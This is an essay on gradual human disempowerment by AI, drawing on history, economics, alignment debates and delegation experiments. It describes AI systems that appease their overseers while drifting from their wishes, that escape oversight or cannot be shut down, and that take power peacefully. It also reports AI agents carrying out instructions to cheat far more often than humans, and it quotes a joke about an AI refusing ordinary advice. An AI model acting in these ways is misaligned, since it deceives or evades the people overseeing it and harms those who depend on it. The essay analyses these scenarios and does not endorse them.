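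Many people hope that governments will tax AI companies and give everyone an income, which would put people in roughly the position of Qatari citizens. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people who used to fund the government would instead depend on it for their income. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of those colleagues, adds that citizens would then compete for shares of money they did not help to produce. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he compared them to baby birds in a nest, where food for one means less for another.

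### Crowds and the soldiers who face them

Rulers who can do without taxes still need somebody to stop a revolt. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a country. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The non-violent campaigns were also about four times as large, averaging some 200,000 participants.

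Chenoweth and Stephan think size helps a campaign partly because a large crowd includes people soldiers and officials know. When protesters filled the centre of Belgrade in October 2000 to remove Slobodan Milošević, police disobeyed orders to fire. One policeman later explained that he knew his children would be in the crowd. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed if members of the security forces changed sides or refused to act.

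Bahrain shows how a ruler can prevent this. Chenoweth had observed that hardly any government survived once 3.5% of its people were actively protesting. In 2011 more than 6% of Bahrain's population joined protests against the monarchy, but the protests failed. Few of the police and soldiers on the monarchy's side had children in the crowd. Most Bahrainis are Shia Muslims, while the royal family is Sunni and had filled the police and army with Sunnis, many of them from Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent forces to help.

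For centuries, rulers have wanted to depend less on their own people for soldiers, and they have often used foreign troops instead. Onorato and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the Dutch army in the early seventeenth century was foreign, as were more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command in some battles of the Thirty Years War. But foreign soldiers want pay, may desert, and sometimes make friends with local people. AI soldiers aligned to the ruler would do none of this, so they would reduce the ruler's dependence on people even further.

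The figures on civil resistance don't prove that refusals bring governments down. Soldiers may desert a ruler because they see he is about to fall anyway, and people may choose peaceful protest when they already expect the police to hold back. It would still be surprising if it made no difference whether the police fired.

This means of correction has been getting weaker. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that non-violent campaigns had succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s, but less than 34% of the time since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8%. Average peak turnout fell from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%. Chenoweth suspects that campaigns have come to rely too much on marches organised quickly online and too little on strikes, and that governments have learned to divide their opponents. No government had AI soldiers during this period, so they can't explain the fall. But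 if Chenoweth is right about strikes, automation would weaken campaigns further, because people without jobs can't strike.

### Labour or violence

Many rulers have depended heavily on their people and still treated them terribly, so being needed is not enough to secure decent treatment. Lords needed serfs to work their land, and cotton planters in the American South needed slaves.

In the LessWrong discussion of the Mechanize essay, a commenter argues that Kulveit and his colleagues have picked the wrong cause for the decent treatment of ordinary people. The commenter says that ordinary people's labour was always valuable, yet the powerful nearly always treated them badly. Their treatment improved only when firearms made mass armies worthwhile, because any peasant can fire a gun. On this view, decent treatment will end when AI weapons make mass armies useless, even if human labour keeps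 its value and humans remain in charge.

Kulveit replied that violence isn't a unique source of power, because people can convert one form of power into another. A government with oil money can hire mercenaries, for example. He added that modern armies are already small and could put down much larger revolts than they face, but that economic interests and culture hold them back. The commenter was not persuaded, and observed that Russia's government still wants a larger population for more soldiers.

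The timing fits Kulveit's view better. European armies had used firearms for centuries before governments began to treat ordinary people noticeably better, and Onorato and colleagues found that armies became massive only with the railway. Russia conscripted and armed serfs from the early eighteenth century, yet serfdom lasted until 1861. Democracy also spread in the decades after 1970, when armies were shrinking. But the commenter is right that the value of labour can't be the whole explanation.

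A 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky helps explain what is missing. An employer in their model can get people to work by paying them or by using force, and force is more profitable when workers have nowhere else to go. A labor shortage has two opposite effects. It raises the price of what workers produce, which makes it more profitable to force them to work. But other employers also want them, so workers can escape more easily.

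The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, making labour scarce almost everywhere. Serfdom gradually disappeared in England over the next two centuries, despite laws that tried to hold down wages. It later became harsher in much of eastern Europe, where towns were fewer and weaker, so a serf who ran away had fewer places to go. Landowners there could also sell grain at good prices to the west. Lords in both regions needed their peasants, but English peasants could leave more easily.

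Being needed therefore gives people power only if they can withhold what their rulers need. Workers can do this by striking or emigrating, and soldiers by refusing to shoot. Slavery and serfdom worked by taking these options away. This narrows the first answer to the objection but does not refute it. Feedback through participation is only as strong as the means of correction people have along with it, but people whose work nobody wants gain nothing by withholding it.

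The model also implies that automation by AI could remove one of the oldest motives for oppression, because an employer with no use for labour has no reason to force anybody to work. But people whose labour is not needed may still have things that others want. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that European settlers in North America wanted labour from enslaved Africans but land from Native Americans. The settlers bought and bred enslaved Africans, and drove out or killed much of the native population. Their laws made the child of an enslaved woman a slave, whoever the father was, which increased the number of slaves. But the settlers tended to stop counting people as Native American if they had too few native ancestors, which reduced the number who could claim land.

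### How bad life can get when people are needed

Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. This is a weaker claim than saying that needed people live well, and it fits the history better, since a landowner who starved all his serfs would have had no harvest.

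Even this limit protects a workforce as a whole rather than each person in it. Planters in the Caribbean often found it cheaper to buy newly enslaved Africans than to keep the ones they had in good health. In 1932 and 1933 the Soviet government took so much grain from its peasants that millions of them starved, although it needed their labour.

Some people live well even though their rulers don't need them. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and don't fight, yet they receive a large share of public spending. They have votes, and their children would object if a government abandoned them. This suggests that explicit alignment and affection can keep people living well for a long time. But pensioners are a minority in countries that still depend on everybody else, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. Nobody knows whether these arrangements would last if the whole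 population were in the same position.

Duvenaud thinks formal rights would not last on their own. His example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs. They still missed out on most of the new wealth, and he believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Kings once owned everything and held absolute power, but became figureheads with little room to act. He fears that people who formally own a machine economy could lose out in the same way, since they wouldn't be producing anything or making the decisions. Whether owners would lose control of AI systems that obeyed them depends on how those systems compete.

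His examples are less gloomy than he makes them sound. Dukes who owned coalfields or parts of London made fortunes from industry, and aristocrats dominated British cabinets until late in the nineteenth century. Their decline took several generations, and most of them still lived in large houses during it. The kings of Denmark and Sweden kept their palaces when they lost power, while the French and Russian monarchs who resisted too long were killed. But the Danish and Swedish kings lost power to people who bore them little ill will and had something to gain from a peaceful handover.

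Duvenaud also expects governments to have a new reason to restrict people's freedom. They now have to let people move about and organise their own affairs, because otherwise the work wouldn't get done. Most people are too busy with their jobs to spend all day blocking roads. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do and could use AI systems to organise, he thinks a state that allowed as much protest as today might collapse. Governments would then be under pressure to take away the right to protest just when people had lost the ability to strike. This is a guess about a situation that has never existed, and mass unemployment in the 1930s led to dictatorship in Germany but to the New Deal in the United States.

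No natural experiment has yet removed a government's need for workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once. Oil reduces the need for taxpayers and missiles reduce the need for soldiers, but governments that had them still needed people in the other roles. If one kind of dependence can substitute for another, as Kulveit's point about convertible power implies, losing one would do only modest damage. The studies of oil and of the years after 1970 found roughly that. The same reasoning implies that losing the last kind could do much more harm than losing the first.

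## Theoretical arguments and models: aligned AIs working for competing owners

No society has ever run without human work, so arguments about how such a society would treat its people have to rest on theory. Defenders of the objection argue that two aligned AIs have the same conflicts as the two people they work for, and the same reasons to settle them. On this view, if AI negotiators for two countries fail to stop an arms race, human diplomats would probably have failed too. Defenders conclude that aligned AIs face the same coordination problems people have always faced, and no worse ones.

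The theory is right about where the conflicts come from, but the same conflict can do more harm when the two sides have more powerful weapons. How a conflict ends depends on how quickly each side can act and on whether anyone they depend on can make them stop. Even AI that is completely loyal to its owners could change both of these factors.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, described how competition could go wrong in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post from March 2021. It contains several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person or machine is the cause. In the best known, the *production web*, events go roughly as follows:

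1. AI researchers publish a method that makes software much better at language and planning. Competing firms use it to build an assistant that advises managers.
2. Managers discover that the assistant can run their staff directly, and even settle quarrels. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
3. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, make deals faster than anyone else. They trade more and more with each other, until they can operate without buying anything from outside.
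4. One of them builds a version that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who receive generous pay-offs.
5. The companies sell people a wealth of cheap goods. They stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the paper trail. Nobody can win a case against them, because competition law asks whether consumers are worse off.
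6. Even the companies' own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. When everyone finally agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down.
7. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

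He calls such a process *robust* because it continues when somebody interferes with one participant, and *agent-agnostic* because it doesn't matter who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and whoever is in front leads. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Similarly, he thinks aligning or shutting down one company's AI might achieve less than easing the competition among the companies.

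The spread of farming fits this description too, since it didn't matter which tribe planted the first field. But farming societies still needed farmers, while the companies in Critch's story end up needing no people, so the production web supports the objection less than this similarity might suggest.

### Whether the companies' AI is aligned

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who popularised the term "intent alignment", replied under the post that the story mostly doesn't hold if each AI is aligned with its principal. He asked why any company would maximise production when its AI works for shareholders, who presumably want to enjoy the proceeds at some point. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't tell the directors what was happening. If oxygen were running out, and every AI worked for someone who needed it to live, the AIs ought to put as much effort into securing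 oxygen as into building factories. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, likewise thought that the story described ordinary misalignment.

Christiano added that Critch's argument would apply equally well to people trading with each other. He thinks coordination among reasonably aligned AIs closely resembles coordination among people, and that helping existing people and institutions cooperate is therefore generally more useful than research specific to groups of AIs. Defenders of the objection make the same comparison, but Christiano concludes from it that an economy of aligned AIs should mostly make things people want, because today's economy does.

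Critch answered that companies won't wait for perfect alignment, but will start using an AI system once it is reliable enough to protect or improve their own position. Keeping humanity safe would require systems that also cooperate reliably with everyone else's. That is a much higher standard, and meeting it gives no company an advantage over its rivals.

He described how a board of directors might give up control in stages. At first, the AI chief executive meets the directors regularly to check that it has understood what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors ask for fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and competition law may even stand in the way of one.

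Christiano considers this AI plainly misaligned. Alignment researchers are trying to prevent exactly this kind of system, one that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting further from what they really want.

The disagreement is partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns that tiny shortfalls add up. For example, an AI executive that makes each decision correctly 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without a mistake. Mistakes matter less if someone can notice and correct them. But an AI that honestly warns its board and then follows instructions is aligned by the usual definition, whatever happens next, so Critch's story doesn't depend entirely on misalignment. The important question is whether the directors could recall the AI without ruining the company.

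Carl Shulman, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, expected governments to step in before things got that far. A few countries and companies dominate the AI industry, and governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. Aligned AI advisers would tell presidents that unregulated competition was about to kill them along with everybody else. He thought this would motivate presidents as fear of nuclear war does, much more strongly than they are motivated to cut carbon emissions.

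Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. Shulman conceded that America and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

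Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument about extinction. If every AI served someone who wanted to live, it would take an extraordinary failure of bargaining for all those people to die. But humanity could survive and still lose collective control of its future. Christiano's reply relies on AI that serves shareholders, and most people own few shares or none.

### Economic models of full automation

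People who live on wages would need their work to keep its value. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how automation might affect that value. They divide human work into many small tasks, which machines take over in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. The tasks complement each other, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, so doing more of one is of limited use without more of the others.

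In this model, automation pushes workers into the tasks that remain, which makes labour more plentiful there and lowers wages. Investment in machines increases the output of the automated tasks, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is stronger. If there are always enough tasks that are too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, because no employer will pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. Wages can also start to fall before machines reach that limit, if automation outpaces investment.

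Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Some people may go on working, but their wages approach the value of the computing power that could replace them, which could be more or less than they earn today. Because computing power keeps growing much faster than the number of workers, the share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero.

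Both models assume that owners keep what they own, and neither includes a government that might stop needing its citizens. Under these assumptions, they imply that if AI could do everything, nearly all income would go to the owners of machines and other capital. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine tenths of the shares that households hold, and the poorest half own about 1%. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in late 2025 that inequality would then keep growing unless governments around the world taxed capital heavily, because the rich save more of their income and the poor would have no wages to help them catch up.

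### Davidson's critique

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, thinks Kulveit and his colleagues draw the wrong conclusion from the end of human wages. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, he argues that income would still go to humans. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earn wages, companies can add more of them so quickly that competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. If their pay stayed high anyway, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to citizens. People would therefore remain the main customers for films, books and everything else, which would give them considerable influence over culture even if AI produced all of it.

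Davidson makes a similar argument about politics. Only dozens of people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. If engineers have solved alignment, these people can have truthful AI assistants that warn them when they are heading for disaster. They are few enough to negotiate, and they have reason to keep their promises because they will deal with each other repeatedly. He can't see why they would compete so fiercely that they lost their own power. At worst, they could stay in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take charge of whatever those systems had won. He guesses that a world in which alignment works and every human still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

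This is a good argument against the claim that everyone would lose control, but it doesn't support the objection. Davidson accepts that states would have less reason to look after their citizens once nobody needed their work, and that a few owners, executives and officials could end up with nearly all the power. They wouldn't have to plot or break any laws, because competition would gradually remove everyone else's influence.

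Control by these people is not control by humanity. A world like Davidson's would pass the influence test, because what happened would still depend on some humans' wishes. It would fail the majority test at least as badly as the past did. Most people would lose something they once had on the reversal test, because nobody would need their cooperation any more.

Davidson's critique also suggests that, even if nobody has ever steered the world as a whole, a few dozen people with obedient AI, truthful advice and enforceable agreements might manage it. Aligned AI would then have changed a great deal, by giving a small group a kind of control that no king or parliament ever had.

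Davidson also tried to imagine how everybody could lose power, and found the result more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and people who let them act freely get ahead. These people come to believe what suits them, for example that an AI with the goal of making paperclips is entitled to spend resources on it. Many choose assistants that play down the danger. More sensible people keep their investments for a while, but they disapprove of what is happening, start fewer AI companies, and own a smaller share of the world each year. The scenario depends on imperfect alignment, so it doesn't contradict his main argument, but it shows that few people might choose truthful advisers even when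 they are available.

### How quickly owners could lose their share

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that people would remain owners in any meaningful sense. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, his review of the paper by Kulveit and his colleagues, considers a world in which everybody has a superintelligent AI that obeys only its user. Anyone who insists on making decisions personally loses to people who let their AI decide, so before long no human is deciding anything. Mowshowitz doesn't think rivalry among the AIs would protect people any more than checks and balances among humans protect monkeys.

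Davidson answers part of this by arguing that an owner can let her AI make as much money as possible, without checking on it at all, and still own the money. Competition gives her a reason to stop supervising the AI, but not to give it her property.

Competition might still work against owners who spend their money instead of reinvesting it. Christiano tried to estimate how strong this effect would be. He supposed that the average owner reinvests 99% of her income and that one owner reinvests only 95%, and asked what would happen to that owner's share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. He put the loss at about half. In a simple model where everyone earns the same rate of return, it is a little under a third. If the economy grows by a factor of *G*, the average owner reinvests a fraction *a* of her income and one owner reinvests *s*, then that owner's share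 of all wealth changes by a factor of

*G*^(*s*/*a* − 1)

With *G* at 10,000 and *a* at 99%, this gives:

| Income reinvested | Share of world wealth, compared with the start | Wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300 times |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100 times |
| 50% | 1% | 100 times |

Christiano concludes that owners could easily afford to keep themselves safe and comfortable, and the table supports this. Someone who spends half her income becomes a hundred times richer. But her share of the world's wealth falls by 99%, and if influence depends on that share, she loses most of her influence. To keep it, she would have to reinvest nearly everything. People who start with no capital have no share to protect, however thrifty they are.

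He also pointed out that wars and taxes move wealth much faster than differences in saving do. This makes the owners' position less secure than the table implies, because their shares are worth only as much as the claims a government is willing to enforce. Davidson's few dozen people would include whoever commanded the police and the army, and an ordinary investor would keep her dividends only as long as those people let her.

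### Asking aligned AI for advice

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people who had aligned AI would not drift into losing all their power, because they would ask it what was going to happen. If it told them that a certain way of running a company or a country would leave humans with no power, they would choose a different one. He doesn't think this depends on generosity, since shareholders and officials want to keep their own power and will vote to keep it. He does worry that some people will deceive others about what AI is doing in order to gain power for themselves. But he finds it hard to believe that the most powerful people would be deceived by the organisations they run before they thought to ask AI for advice.

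Kulveit replied that Greenblatt overestimates how freely powerful people act even today. In his experience, chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they are supposed to lead in return for money and status, mostly without noticing. He also imagined somebody asking a polite, well-behaved AI about the danger. The AI confirms that people are losing their power and that only a massive reform of the government would help. It then says it can't give advice on destabilising the government because that would be illegal, and offers mental health tips instead.

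The assistant in Kulveit's joke isn't fully aligned with its user, because it puts somebody else's rules first. Greenblatt could fairly say he had a different case in mind. But companies train the assistants most people use, and governments regulate those companies, so people may have to rely on advisers like this.

Another critic denied outright that alignment solves the problem and proposed a simple model. Two teams of humans and AIs compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A's people ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's people ask for the same thing, provided they stay in charge. The critic predicted that team A would survive but that its people would no longer be in power.

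Greenblatt answered that team B's AI could use all the same methods as team A's and let the humans decide what to do with the winnings. It would also have to keep the humans alive, but feeding everyone on Earth costs only about 1% of the world's output, so he thinks team B would win almost half the time. Somebody objected that a firm with ten AI workers would still drive out a firm that spent half of the same budget on one human. Greenblatt agreed that most people might lose their jobs, but said that this wasn't what he was arguing about.

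The result of the contest depends on what "in charge" means. Greenblatt is right that people give up little if they only want to decide what the wealth is eventually used for. But if they want to understand and approve decisions as they are made, they continually slow their team down and will probably lose. Most of the ways ordinary people have been able to correct decisions, such as refusing an order, are slow and put a team at a disadvantage in the same way.

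Advice also doesn't help people who don't want it. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gives the example of Hugo Chávez, who could have consulted the best economists in the world. They would all have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela, but he didn't ask or didn't listen. Byrnes suspects that aligned AI won't make people much wiser, because a system that follows a person's preferences will also follow their preference not to question cherished beliefs.

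Greenblatt acknowledged that even perfect advice to each person separately may not be enough when the solution requires people to act together. In a concert audience where everyone is standing, for example, everyone already knows that they would all be better off sitting down.

### Whether cleverer negotiators reach more agreements

One of Kulveit's co-authors said he wasn't certain that loyal AI representatives would fail to solve collective problems. He said it depended on whether these problems become easier or harder when everybody gets smarter together. For example, if several small states in an arms race each had a superb AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a treaty. But they might also compete to make threats they couldn't take back, or the weaker states might refuse a complicated deal for fear it would eventually leave them with nothing.

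Threats of this kind work like a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing her steering wheel out of the window, but if both do so, they crash. AI systems may be much better than people at making binding commitments, since their owners could let a rival inspect their code. That would make promises easier to believe, which helps people reach agreements, but it would also make threats easier to believe. Aligned AIs would start with the same conflicts as people, but nobody knows whether they would settle more of them, so the claim that they would face the same coordination problems, and no worse, is unproven.

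The same co-author worries about owners who have good representatives but nothing to contribute. He imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. But other people in the city care only about their own growth and security, and since the monkeys' representatives can't devote themselves fully to making money, they end up few and powerless. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent. This is only an analogy, and Greenblatt would say that the monkeys' representatives ought to be as good at making money as anyone else, but the monkeys would owe the same tax however good their representatives were.

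If such trouble arises, people may be able to deal with it as it appears. Davidson expects them to understand a gradual loss of power much better once it has begun, and to have powerful AI to help them respond. He thinks working on risks that could arrive suddenly is more urgent. Mowshowitz also thinks asking an aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment could work, though he wouldn't want it to be the main plan. He worries that by the time people ask, they will have taken steps they can't reverse. For example, if companies have already made superhuman AI available to everyone, it may be impossible to recall.

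### The case that AI could bring real collective control

People may also gain control that they never had before. *The Choice Transition*, the essay which argued that the barriers to steering history are only a matter of degree, suggests that AI could lower them. It predicts that deliberate steering will become the main force in history if some person or group has enough power and meets three conditions:

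- They can see far enough ahead to understand and shape new forces as these emerge.
- They care a good deal about the long-term consequences.
- They can coordinate well enough to carry out what they think would be good.

The world as a whole falls far short of all three today. AI could help with the first through better forecasts, and with the third by making agreements easier to reach. An AI negotiator could work through thousands of possible deals and bring its principal only the promising ones. Two governments that didn't want to reveal their secrets to each other could give them to AI negotiators and delete the negotiators after the talks. AI inspectors could check whether a rival was keeping a treaty without passing on anything else they saw. AI might also help large groups of people deliberate. None of this would automatically make people care more about the distant future, though the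 essay notes that those who already care about it are more likely to invest in shaping what later generations value.

The essay treats such a transition as very likely to happen eventually and unlikely to be reversed. It doesn't assume that the result would be good or democratic. A world republic, a coalition of AI systems or an immortal dictator could be in control. Concentrated power would make the third condition easier to meet, because fewer people would have to agree. Davidson's few dozen owners and officials might therefore be better placed to take control of history than a world of equals.

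The essay also warns that AI could leave less room for humanity to steer its future. Companies today are much less efficient than they could be. A firm can spend some of its money on its owners' values and still survive, partly because its rivals can't expand overnight and have owners and employees with consciences. AI-run rivals might have neither limitation. If they competed hard enough, companies that pursued anything except efficiency and growth could lose their influence, and so could governments. The essay tentatively answers that these AI systems would still be working for principals who could eventually see the wider consequences of this competition and agree to stop it. That might fail if too many of the systems escaped oversight.

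A reader objected that making deliberate steering permanent would be much harder than the essay suggests. Somebody would have to control every kind of competition forever, even the competition between ideas in their own deliberations. People learn by trying things out and keeping what works, so a civilisation that still wanted to improve at anything would always leave room for blind selection. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could control everything permanently. But collective control doesn't have to be complete or permanent. To protect the ozone layer, for example, governments only had to stop companies competing in one narrow way.

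If the people alive now succeeded in taking control of the future and made their decisions permanent, later generations would have less control than people have today. The essay quotes C. S. Lewis, who argued in *The Abolition of Man* that a generation able to make its descendants whatever it pleased would leave them weaker, because they would live under choices it had made for them.

If AI could either make it easier for humanity to steer its future or take away its ability to do so, humanity could miss the opportunity Garfinkel described even if every AI system were aligned.

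### Barnett on handing over power peacefully

Some people accept that humans may lose control to AI and don't mind. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize once described how he thought things were most likely to go wrong. In his scenario, AI takes over nearly all work, and people retire and hold power only in name. At first the AI systems are content to work for them, but then the systems' values drift and they decide they would be better off following different rules. He wrote that this could happen despite nearly perfect alignment and without deception, and that it would be very bad.

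When Kulveit reminded him of this in 2025, Barnett said he still thought it was the most likely way for things to go wrong. But he said he had failed to distinguish violent disempowerment from the peaceful kind he finds acceptable, in which AI systems get legal rights and people hire them to run society. He also wants to speed up AI because he believes it will lead to medical advances that could save billions of lives.

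Someone asked Barnett about AI systems that legally bought up farmland until people could no longer feed themselves. He replied that it would be bad if large numbers of people died destitute, whether humans or AIs were to blame, but he thinks this is unlikely because automation would create so much wealth. People could live on welfare, charity, help from relatives, interest, dividends, or the sale of what they owned. A few could do jobs such as childcare, where customers might prefer a human.

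Most of these sources of income depend on somebody else's goodwill, and selling a house brings in money only once. Barnett may still be right that people would be comfortable if the economy grew as much as he expects. But his distinction is about how people lose control, and he doesn't deny that they lose it. The AI systems he has in mind would also own property and pursue their own interests, so they wouldn't be aligned with a principal in the usual sense.

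Barnett's argument also has the same gap as the composition inference. Even if every transfer of power to AI is voluntary, each person agrees only to their own transaction. A farmer may sell her field to an AI-run company, and a minister may let an AI system draft the budget, but neither has agreed to a country where people own no farmland and can't follow what their government does. That result would be an unchosen aggregate of voluntary transactions.

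Barnett could reply that he cares whether people live long and prosperous lives, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone chose the arrangement. That position is consistent, but people also value control as insurance in case things go badly. If they came to regret a peaceful handover, they would have to take property and authority away from AI systems that had acquired both legally, and the courts would side with the AI systems.

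## Controlled experiments: people and AI systems as delegates

Theory does not show whether AI delegates would carry out orders that people refuse, or whether a group of them would settle its conflicts better or worse than people do. Researchers have begun small experiments on both questions. Some researchers give people and AI systems the same instructions, and others have several AI systems work on a shared task.

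### Instructions to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that used two simple tests of honesty. In the die-roll test, participants watched ten rolls of a die, reported the results, and earned one cent for each pip they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

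The researchers asked 390 people, the principals, to write instructions telling someone else how to report the rolls for them. Another 975 people acted as agents and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what their principal wanted. AI systems received the same instructions. Both kinds of agent nearly always obeyed a request to be honest. When the principal wanted a six every time, human agents fully complied about 40% of the time, and about half of them refused. The AI systems complied about 95% of the time.

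In the other test, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. Some principals wanted their agent to declare nothing, and the agents responded as follows.

| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| AI | 35% | 4% | 61% |

The AI systems were completely honest as often as the people were, but they cheated fully more than twice as often. Many human agents cheated less than instructed (the middle column), perhaps because they felt uneasy, though some may have misread what their principal wanted. A ruler's staff can likewise carry out a harsh order slowly or halfway, so he gets less than he wanted even if nobody openly refuses.

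Delegating to a machine had less effect on what people asked for, at least when they wrote their instructions in ordinary language. In the die-roll test, they requested no more cheating from machines than from humans. In the tax test, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%.

The way people gave their instructions mattered much more. Of the participants who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. That fell to about 75% among those who told a machine which number to report for each roll, and to about 50% among those who chose examples for it to learn from. When people just set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because nobody has to spell out the lie. But human bosses can also set a target and avoid asking how their staff will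 meet it, and nobody in the experiment used a dial to instruct a human agent.

The researchers then added one of three reminders to the AI systems' instructions to try to stop them cheating: a general appeal to fairness, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting. Any of these made GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly honest. In the die-roll test, the three newer models kept cheating most of the time unless the ban came at the end of the principal's own message. A principal who wants to cheat has no reason to add such a ban, so somebody else would have to insert it and write a new one for each kind of wrongdoing. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

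These results support the first answer to the objection, that human staff are a check which obedient AI would remove. But the human agents lost at most a dollar by refusing, and people who could lose their jobs might obey more often. Principals can also choose their staff. In a further experiment, principals picked an agent after seeing its past reports, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. A ruler who recruits this way would meet less resistance from his staff than from a random sample of Americans.

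### Milgram's volunteers and later replications

People obey much more harmful orders when an authority figure is standing beside them. In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, raising the voltage each time. The volunteers did not know that the man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, 25 out of 40 went all the way to 450 volts, although they could hear him crying out in the next room.

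Milgram ran many other versions of his experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 volunteers in total, and found that 43.6% had continued to the maximum shock. The rate varied greatly with the situation.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Somebody else pressed the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Standard version | 25 of 40 |
| Victim in the same room | 16 of 40 |
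| Experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter was called away | 9 of 40 |
| Victim was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow volunteers refused | 4 of 40 |

Few people would shock a friend, which fits the story of the Belgrade policeman who would not fire on a crowd that included his children. Refusal also spread from one person to another. If it spreads the same way among officials, replacing half of them with AI could remove more than half of the resistance, because the remaining humans would see fewer colleagues refuse. But nearly everyone went along when somebody else pressed the switch, and many jobs in a large organisation also involve assisting with an act that someone else carries out.

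The human agents in the tests of cheating also worked without a boss in the room, and between about 25% and 40% of them fully complied. Similarly, 23% and 38% of Milgram's volunteers went to the end after the experimenter had left. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the tasks are so different. But fear of confrontation could also explain it. Some psychologists think this fear was largely why Milgram's volunteers obeyed, and an agent who gets orders on a screen can disobey without confronting anyone.

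For ethical reasons, researchers can no longer repeat Milgram's full procedure. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, when the victim first protests, because 79% of Milgram's volunteers who passed that point had continued to the end. The Psychologist reports that 70% of Burger's volunteers were willing to go further, compared with 82.5% in the 1960s. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) used a similar procedure in Poland but left out the victim's demand to be released. In their study, 36 of 40 volunteers pressed every switch, compared with 31 of another 40 who had first helped the victim learn the material. This difference could be due to chance.

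Emilie Caspar, who used real shocks, reports the lowest rate of refusal. She writes in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers she had tested disobeyed her, or about 3%.

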